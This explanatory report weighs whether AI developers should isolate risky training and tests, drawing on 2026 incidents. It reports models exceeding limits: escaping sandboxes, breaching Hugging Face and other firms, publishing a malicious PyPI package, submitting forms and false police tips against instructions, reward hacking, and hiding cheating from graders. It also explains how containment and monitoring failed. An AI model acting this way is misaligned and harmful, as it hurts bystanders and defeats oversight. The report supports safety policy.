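# Should frontier AI developers run risky training and tests on their own isolated systems?

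## What counts as a risky run, and whose computers it uses

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train and test each model before release, and much of that work now consists of letting the model run programs, browse websites and, in security tests, attack practice networks. In 2026, models from at least three developers got onto the open internet during tests and breached real organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

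For a generation, software firms ran malware samples and unfinished apps in isolated environments so that a fault could not damage anyone else's machines. They treated this rule as settled until the breaches. Security specialists now disagree over whether it still suits AI models, who should run the tests, and what a developer owes to people whose services a model may hit.

### Why an unreleased model can reach outsiders

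Most products cannot hurt strangers before they go on sale. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the example of a carmaker that lets its staff drive overpowered trucks around a closed arena, where they may wreck the trucks but harm nobody outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI instead to an aeroplane on a test flight that crashes onto people who never boarded it.

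A model on its own only produces text. It can affect other people's computers when a developer connects it to software that turns the text into actions, such as a browser or a program that executes code, and that software can reach those computers. This is true whether or not the public can use the model.

An unreleased model may also have fewer restraints than a released one, both in its training and in the protections around it. OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that models in development may not yet have finished safety and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the models involved ran without the cyber safeguards and automatic review systems that surround its public products.

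OpenAI drew a practical line around risky runs in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, the requirement covered every use with tools. It is sensible to consider both a model's capability and its access to tools, but this line leaves out smaller models that do smaller harm. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's lighter models, submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In another run, a Claude model sent a police tip form containing invented information, which was flagged as spam and went no further. Neither act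 took any hacking skill. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these and similar cases to be minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### How a reinforcement learning run works

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The model receives a written description and replies with a command, perhaps to list the project's files. A control program passes the command to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that carries out the model's actions and is meant to contain their effects. The sandbox returns the output as text, the model issues its next command, and so on until the attempt ends.

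A grader, often another program, then scores the result, for example by checking whether the repaired program now gives correct answers. The training software uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the commands in high-scoring attempts become more probable. A test, or evaluation, works the same way, except that the score goes to the researchers and the weights don't change.

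Much depends on the grader. If it checks only the finished program, it carries no information about the route, and a repair that the model worked out scores the same as one that it copied from somewhere it had no permission to visit. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that the problem is acute when models can write and run code or reach the internet, because such flexible tools open many unintended ways to complete a task. Researchers call the result reward hacking: the model collects a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. In training, a trick that pays becomes more frequent. Anthropic has had to remove or repair training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, as The Tribune reported, so the concern is more than theoretical. A badly built run can strengthen the very habit that containment exists to stop. (Containment here means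 all the technical limits that keep a model's actions within the systems it has authority to use.)

OpenAI described its research sandboxes as a usable computer for each run, with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages. Engineers set network access separately, so two runs could use the same kind of sandbox and differ entirely in what they could contact. Some runs had no internet or tools by design, while others had limited browsing or could fetch packages through an internal copy of public software libraries.

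### Why developers switch safeguards off

A public model typically has two restraints against misuse. It is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, screen its inputs and outputs. Both interfere with measuring what the model can do. When a model refuses to attack a practice server, the tester doesn't learn whether the attack would have worked.

In a reduced-safeguard test, the developer or evaluator switches off refusals and filters to measure what a model can do. OpenAI does not use its production classifiers when it runs ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it does this to estimate the upper limit of the model's cyber skill and to design safeguards to match. Some developers also keep "helpful-only" variants of a model for such work, which lack the guardrails of the public version.

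Many of these tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In a common format, capture-the-flag, the model must break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, asked models to get through three connected simulated environments to reach a final flag. AISI had also disabled the classifiers, as OpenAI (2026) explained in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

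This arrangement removes the model's restraints during runs that instruct it to attack something, so safety depends mostly on containment. OpenAI has stressed that such configurations do not reflect ordinary use of its products. That is fair, but it does not protect outsiders. In one test that OpenAI described, the model mistook someone else's website for part of the exercise.

### Ownership and connection

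Proposals to keep risky runs on a developer's "own isolated systems" combine two independent properties, ownership and isolation. A company can own all its servers and leave the network open, or rent them all and isolate them. Ownership determines who controls access to the machines and who is responsible for them, while the network connections determine what a model's commands can reach.

When a developer refers to its own systems, it may mean systems that it controls on hardware someone else owns. OpenAI said in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that it operates some of the world's largest AI training supercomputers. The architecture described there runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

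Isolation comes in degrees. The strictest is an air gap, which physically separates a network from all others, so that data moves only by hand or through a one-way device. But people use the term loosely. The software vendor SUSE, in its guide to installing AI systems offline, also counts "logical" air gaps, which use firewalls and similar software controls on a machine that still has a network connection. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls "airgap" "an underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved in running services whose value depends on being online. It prefers to speak of flexible network isolation, arguing that people need access to computers to manage them.

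A run with no live internet is less isolated than an air-gapped one. The model's tools cannot reach real websites, but the machines may keep other links. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI cut back its sandboxes' connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Models in such a run can also still use a browser. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in the training arrangement OpenAI announced in October 2026, models use browsers and other computer tools on stored web pages.

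An allowlist is a short list of outside services that a sandbox may contact, with everything else blocked. For example, Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked general outbound requests from users' code but let two common package installers fetch software through selected proxies. The least restrictive option is open internet access, where the model's tools can reach real sites and services as they run.

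The grid below crosses the two questions. Cells that name an organisation describe real arrangements, and the others are invented illustrations.

| Who owns the machines | Air gap | No live internet | Allowlist | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A cluster in a closed hall; staff carry data in on drives | A coding task in a sandbox with no outside line | A coding task that may fetch packages from one approved library | A research task with a browser that loads real sites |
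| Rented cloud | A server hall that the provider reserves for one customer and links to nothing else | Training on leased servers that block all outside traffic | Training on leased servers that may contact one licence service | A shopping agent on leased servers that visits real shops |
| Outside evaluator | A practice network in a sealed room, with the model delivered on disk | Irregular's tests from August 2026 | A practice network whose attackers may download tools from one named site | Irregular's earlier tests, by mistake |
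| Government | Microsoft's model for US intelligence agencies | A military practice network with no outside line | A national laboratory's test that may query one approved database | AISI's test of July 2026, on purpose |

The Microsoft entry is a working service, not a test. Manson (2024) reported Microsoft's claim that this was the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet. The service shows that a finished model can be used on secret documents behind an air gap, but it offers much less guidance on training a new one.

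Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, appears twice in the same row because the owner stayed the same while the connection changed. It had meant its range to be sealed and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that some models had taken offensive actions in the real world as a result. The safety of such a run depended on the network's actual settings, regardless of the plan. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

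The grid also leaves out who judges the results. An outsider can examine a model without owning the machines it runs on. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the independent assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, and Apollo's team of six will work within the company for four months.

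### Three senses of "third party"

"Third party" is also a confusing term, because writers use it for three different roles. A host supplies the computers or service on which a run takes place, as Azure did in OpenAI's 2024 architecture. An outside evaluator is a company, institute or government body, such as Irregular or AISI, that tests a model it did not develop. A bystander is a person or organisation that has no part in a run but whose systems the model reaches. In a single report, OpenAI used the phrase for a software supplier's product, an assessment by two research groups and online services that its models had entered.

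The distinction matters because hosts and evaluators have normally agreed to some involvement. They can negotiate terms, charge for the risk or decline the work, while bystanders have had no chance to do so.

One company can still fall into two categories. Modal, a cloud provider, hosted a customer's sandbox that OpenAI's models used on the way to Hugging Face, so it was a host to its customer and a bystander to OpenAI's test. Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left the sandbox exposed and that Modal's platform had not been compromised, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

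### Guarding the weights and containing the actions

Security teams at AI developers long worried mainly about a different threat, the theft of model weights. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. To counter this threat, OpenAI proposed in 2024 encryption that keeps weights unreadable until they reach the right chip, guarded buildings, and rules that require two people for sensitive operations. RAND, a US research institute, set out five security levels in its 2024 report on protecting weights. In this kind of theft, the attacker is a person, usually an outsider or a disloyal employee, and the loss occurs when a file leaves the developer's systems.

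Containment deals with a model that already has permission to run code on the developer's systems. The harm occurs when one of its commands takes effect on someone else's machine, even if the model's weights never move. By August 2026, OpenAI was describing security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", a much broader aim than preventing theft.

A system can protect a model's weights from theft but fail to contain the model's actions, or the reverse. A data centre with encrypted weights and armed guards stops a thief from getting the weights, but if its sandbox has a browser that opens any website, the model can still send a false report to a police force. If a disconnected computer sits in an unlocked office, the model can't send commands to the outside world, but anyone can walk off with the disk. Individual controls can also serve only one of these purposes.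 A cap on outgoing data hinders the theft of a very large weights file but doesn't stop the model from submitting a web form, which takes a few lines of text.

Network isolation can protect both bystanders and model weights, so people easily confuse the two aims. But OpenAI conceded in 2024 that isolation did not suit every use, such as internet-facing tools, which are the tools that make a run risky to bystanders. The two aims can also conflict. If an evaluator wants to test a model behind a true air gap, the developer must hand over a copy of the weights. This protects bystanders but gives thieves a second copy to target.

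### The positions in dispute

In a statement quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI argued for isolation, saying that developers should train frontier models with no internet access given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Insurance Journal that testers must get as close as possible to the real threat. He and others have suggested that certain models may therefore need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. The case for outside evaluators is that a developer should not be the only judge of whether its models and safeguards are safe. Anthropic accepted this argument when it pledged to give independent assessors employee-level access.

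## The 2026 incidents compared

All sides of the dispute argue from the same few incidents, but those incidents had different causes. Before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI had cut its test off from the internet but let the models use one internal service, and they got out through flaws in that service. In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, the network was misconfigured, so a test that both companies believed was sealed was connected to the internet. In other cases, the tester deliberately gave a model live internet access, and the model used it to do something nobody had authorised.

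The incidents involved three kinds of failure that need different remedies: a permitted service that failed, a misconfigured boundary, and a connection left open on purpose. A developer can remove a risky service or put a second barrier behind it. It can find a misconfigured boundary by checking, before the run starts, whether the machines can reach the internet. These measures don't help when the connection is deliberate, because the boundary is working as designed. Outsiders then depend on the model's conduct and on whoever is monitoring it.

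### What OpenAI was testing

The run that ended at Hugging Face was an ExploitGym evaluation with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Many copies of two models worked on the tasks as agents, each able to run commands in its own sandbox and continue without a person's help. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI had no plan to release it.

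OpenAI ran the test in its own research environment, using cloud sandboxes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages from a service that OpenAI hosted internally. That service needed an internet connection to collect the packages. The models therefore had an indirect path to the internet from the start, and containment depended on the service passing along only packages.

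OpenAI also intended agents with different tasks to work separately, but the agents exchanged information through the package service, so what one agent discovered became available to the rest.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that could not find a solution searched for one online and inferred that Hugging Face might host it.

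Many of the agents already had the hidden text they had to retrieve. But they had read published material about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had obtained the text by the proper method, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the intrusion gained the agents nothing, not even a better score.

### The warning signs from May

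The first sign came two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so it could not do the task as written. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Over the next few days, agents in another training run began using the service to ask one another for missing files.

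By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this activity at about the time it began, but the people who later led the security response did not learn how significant it was.

Other agents reached outsiders in May by a more ordinary route, the filtered web access that OpenAI had chosen to give some training runs. On 13 May an agent in one of these runs used a Hugging Face user's credential, which was already exposed online, to search for a file. On 26 May agents used six such credentials to create a repository, or store of files, on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May incidents to the July intrusion.

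On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until the volume of activity knocked the package service offline on 4 July.

The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw it knew about. It told the supplier on 6 July and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access.

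Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The criticism is fair for 27 June and 5 July, when responders had direct evidence that a test had spread beyond its limits. It is harder to justify for May, when a single team had part of the information. The July repair was also narrow, closing one hole in one service before the same models resumed the same tasks with that service still available.

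The delay may have changed the models too. The research prototype was in training during the weeks when agents could get out through the package service. OpenAI later reviewed one of the prototype's training runs and found that agents probed the systems around them more as the run went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July, but it has not shown how much.

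### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent collected 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were already exposed online and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its real users. They ran their own code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

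They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and said the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's later report listed rows from private datasets and a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file came from CyberGym, another security test, which fits OpenAI's conclusion that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks.

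The other main victim was a customer of Modal that was running a CyberGym application on Modal's cloud service. The application ran in a container, an isolated space that the customer had left exposed, and the agents took it over. They found no answers there, so they used the container as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also stored stolen material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no other effect on that company's systems. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to report limited use of four accounts on outside services.

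After the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package service. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

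### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who cites the company's timeline, which lists more than 17,000 separate actions by the agents. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

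After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in after an alert on 19 July about their activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that it had found an OpenAI machine's address in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had ended the attack without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's monitoring had detected a threat to OpenAI, but it did not alert the company during the attack that its agents were inside another company's systems.

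OpenAI then shut the work down in stages. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from the research sandboxes and at first denied them all outbound network access. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It found and stopped one more version of the family on 29 July.

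### The breaches in Irregular's environment

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found worrying transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

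All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in or through an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic's instructions described the setting as a simulation and set no limits on where Claude could search for the hidden text. Neither company knew the connection was open.

Anthropic rated the Claude Opus 4.7 incident as the most serious in impact. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

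In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

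In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after it failed to reach its fictional one. It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs tests on this scale will still see rare events. The number of runs is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one run put harmful code on 15 systems.

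Irregular has blamed a configuration error, while Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between the two companies that left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that either company could have caught it by checking every internet path before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Dubach noted that OpenAI had described incidents involving Irregular and the AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

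### A fourth breach and a revised explanation

Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search of the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. The runs included a January 2026 breach in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it could not abort its task. The environment came from the same partner and had the same fault. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

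Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring about large breaches, but finding four known cases does not show how many unknown ones the search would miss.

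The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now thinks it gave those statements too much weight. It found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though someone could get hurt.

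To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had received some credit in July for stopping on its own, continued in most of the repeat runs.

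These results weaken one of Anthropic's first suggestions, that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the attacks. Such instructions might have restrained Opus 4.7, but the evidence for Mythos 5 is much less encouraging. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to real systems because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

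The open network connection made the attacks possible. Anthropic believes that none of the four breaches would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Faults in the models made the attacks worse and longer, and individual runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic's response went beyond the faulty environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its internal ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It also paused some training and required reassigned teams to meet set security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

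### Harm through a connection that was open on purpose

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of smaller cases in which the models had live web access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that they came from internal use as well as tests. The cases included the invented police tip and the online form that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted against instructions. The Tribune reported that some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

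Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a scientific analysis tool on a university's website. It then found a weakness in the tool and exploited it to run commands on the university's server. Other models obtained information that a website charges for. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, none of these cases involved customer data or its own internal systems, and that all were much less severe than the breaches it had reported before.

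The comparison is reasonable if the measure is stolen data or damaged systems. But these cases may affect a wider range of people. The earlier breaches mostly affected technology companies, some with security staff. Police who receive a false report face a different problem, as does an agency that has to work out whether a form came from a real person.

The models in these cases did not need to escape because they had already been given web access to work with websites, and a normal browser can submit forms as well as read them. Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public tests or moved them offline. In Anthropic's trials, its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions stopped all the reported cases, though success on known cases is weaker evidence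 than success on new ones.

The AI Security Institute's July test of Mythos 5 also belongs here, which is why Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes it from the breaches at Irregular.

### Tasks that went wrong first

Many of these incidents, across all three kinds of failure, began when a model could not do its task in the intended way. OpenAI's agent needed online files that it could not open, and later agents faced tasks that no model had ever solved. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model could not reach their practice targets. The university's analysis tool returned an error.

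OpenAI said that it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure, across very large runs, that a model can solve every problem as intended. Anthropic admitted that before these incidents it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no proper solution within its limits. It has since added such a test. A broken task doesn't excuse the model's behaviour, but developers can check for one before a run begins.

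The OpenAI case differs from the Anthropic breaches in scale. Each Anthropic run involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. OpenAI's agents pooled credentials and discoveries across runs that were officially separate, so the limits on any one sandbox were a poor guide to what the group could do. Anthropic has also stressed that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude used an open path. That distinction matters for judging the models' skill and choosing a repair, but it made little difference to the affected companies.

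### Who has checked the accounts

Of the 2026 incidents, the Hugging Face intrusion is the best corroborated by outside organisations. Hugging Face investigated before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and its evidence matched OpenAI's on the stolen credentials and on an account the agents had used. OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the models' behaviour and published their own report.

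Hugging Face could confirm what happened on its own servers, but not what happened inside OpenAI in May and June. The account of who saw which warning, and why the tests continued, comes mainly from OpenAI. The company has an obvious interest in how that account reads, although it published several facts that reflect badly on itself. It also disclosed that agents had sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors use.

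Anthropic's disclosures have had less independent checking. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so they had not begun investigations that could be compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, the most troubling case, so outsiders can check its interpretation. It has also signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Preparations for that access have already brought the January breach to light.

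The account of the October cases comes from Anthropic itself. The company briefed the White House and notified the agencies concerned, so they can check their records, but notifying them does not independently confirm the account. The AI Security Institute reported that the model in the July test had not escaped its sandbox and that the institute had found no resulting real-world harm. The institute is independent of Anthropic, but it was reporting on its own test.

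Discovery was often slow. Eight months passed between Anthropic's January breach and its disclosure. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August, and Google disclosed one in September that dated from a test in May. The public record of 2026 therefore includes only what developers, testers and victims have found so far. It probably understates the number of minor cases, which leave fewer traces and give victims less reason to investigate.

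The table covers the incidents described in detail above, roughly in the order in which they happened.

| Date | Developer and model | Owner of the environment | Intended connection | Kind of failure | Bystanders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026; disclosed 9 September | Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | No internet | Misconfigured boundary | Outside parties that Anthropic has not named |
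| April 2026 or later; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Irregular | No internet | Misconfigured boundary | A company that shared its name with the fictional target |
| April 2026 or later; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | Irregular | No internet | Misconfigured boundary | PyPI, the operators of 15 systems, and a security company among them |
| April 2026 or later; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic: internal research model | Irregular | No internet | Misconfigured boundary | A company with an application on the internet |
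| 13 and 26 May 2026 | OpenAI: models in training | OpenAI | Filtered web access | Connection left open on purpose | Hugging Face and users whose exposed credentials the agents used |
| 8–13 July 2026 | OpenAI: research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No direct internet; packages from an internal service | Permitted service that failed | Hugging Face and some of its users, a Modal customer, and holders of accounts on other services |
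| July 2026; reported 4 August | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | AI Security Institute | Live internet access | Connection left open on purpose | No resulting harm found, according to the institute |
| Disclosed 9 October 2026 | Anthropic: several Claude models | Anthropic | Live internet access | Connection left open on purpose | A university, a police tip service, government agencies and a provider of paid data |

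## The case for cutting frontier runs off from the live internet

In every incident in the table, a model sent commands over the internet to someone else's machine. Supporters of isolation want developers to cut that connection while they train or test a model, and to restore it only once they have good evidence of how the model behaves.

The idea is older than the current models. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied how to confine an advanced AI that could only answer questions, and concluded that it would be safer than an unrestricted one but still potentially dangerous. In 2016, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy addressed a problem closer to the present dispute. They wrote that a developer would want to test an advanced AI before trusting it, but that the test itself might not be safe.

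### The four premises

Developers train and test models partly to find out whether the models will behave as intended, so they cannot assume good behaviour when deciding how to run that work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and says that the company therefore leans heavily on restricting what models can access. Anthropic said in October that alignment training alone might not prevent unintended actions, The Tribune reported. Anthropic's July disclosures support this, since the Claude models that broke into three organisations had, according to the company, been through their usual safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions that it sometimes tests.

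Testers also remove models' protections on purpose, as Anthropic confirmed was the case in tests at Irregular and the AI Security Institute. *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*, Red Sky Alliance's repost of a TechCrunch article from August 2026, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI risk programme at the University of Cambridge. He thought it good practice to test models in this state but warned that a model could do considerable harm if it got out. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the cloud storage company Box, said that testers should act as though they were putting "the most capable hacker in the world" inside the environment.

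The harm then falls on people who never agreed to the risk. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A notice doesn't mean an organisation suffered damage, but none of them had a say in the runs. Developers, by contrast, can protect themselves. Anthropic ran its July tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, but this didn't protect the outside companies that the tests could reach over the internet.

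The last premise is that cutting the connection works whatever the model intends. A refusal depends on the model's training, and an instruction depends on the model obeying it and on its writer having thought of everything. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its invented tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, Southern reported. In another case, an unreleased Claude model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Neither mistake required bad intent, and without a live connection both would have ended inside the sandbox.

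Monitoring can catch such mistakes, but only after they begin. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, they then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. A harmful run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone meets the targets. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published did its damage in about an hour.

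Actual responses can be slower still. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within about 15 minutes, but the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. OpenAI said in November that it could now halt a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That shortens the final step, but a person or system must first notice the problem and decide to give the order.

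### How far the argument goes

People who accept these premises call for different degrees of isolation. Stella Biderman, executive director of the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told TechCrunch that developers building such models "want to do it on an air-gapped network" with "very serious isolation". Ceylan asked for a less drastic measure, in which testers find and remove every route from the sandbox to the internet and to other sensitive systems. OpenAI's rule removes live internet access but leaves some links in place.

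The premise that a model's intentions don't matter is strictly true only of Biderman's version, in which the network has no links to the outside. The argument for isolation gets weaker with each link that remains. If software blocks the links, safety depends on that software having no flaw that the model can find, and OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in almost every service the company had left connected.

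The premises explain why live access is dangerous during training and testing, but they don't establish that developers can do without it. OpenAI says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", Engadget reported. That is one company's judgement of its own needs, and "most" allows for exceptions. It still carries some weight, because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and has strong commercial reasons to want its models to practise there.

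### OpenAI's rules from August to October

OpenAI was already restricting connections before its models began breaking out, but its aim was to prevent the theft of model weights. In 2025 the company kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved internet access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. This default evidently still allowed connected runs such as those of May 2026.

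After that intrusion, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 18 August it announced that it required stronger sandboxes for software that executes code written by a model. It had also begun separating riskier work from the internet so that a single break-in, to either a run or a supporting service, should not be enough to get a model online. This addressed the weakness from July, when the package service was the only barrier. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, its specialised cyber models and all other cyber work.

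OpenAI announced a more general rule on 23 October. It would train frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards could "justify broader internet access". Engadget noted that the company had not described those safeguards.

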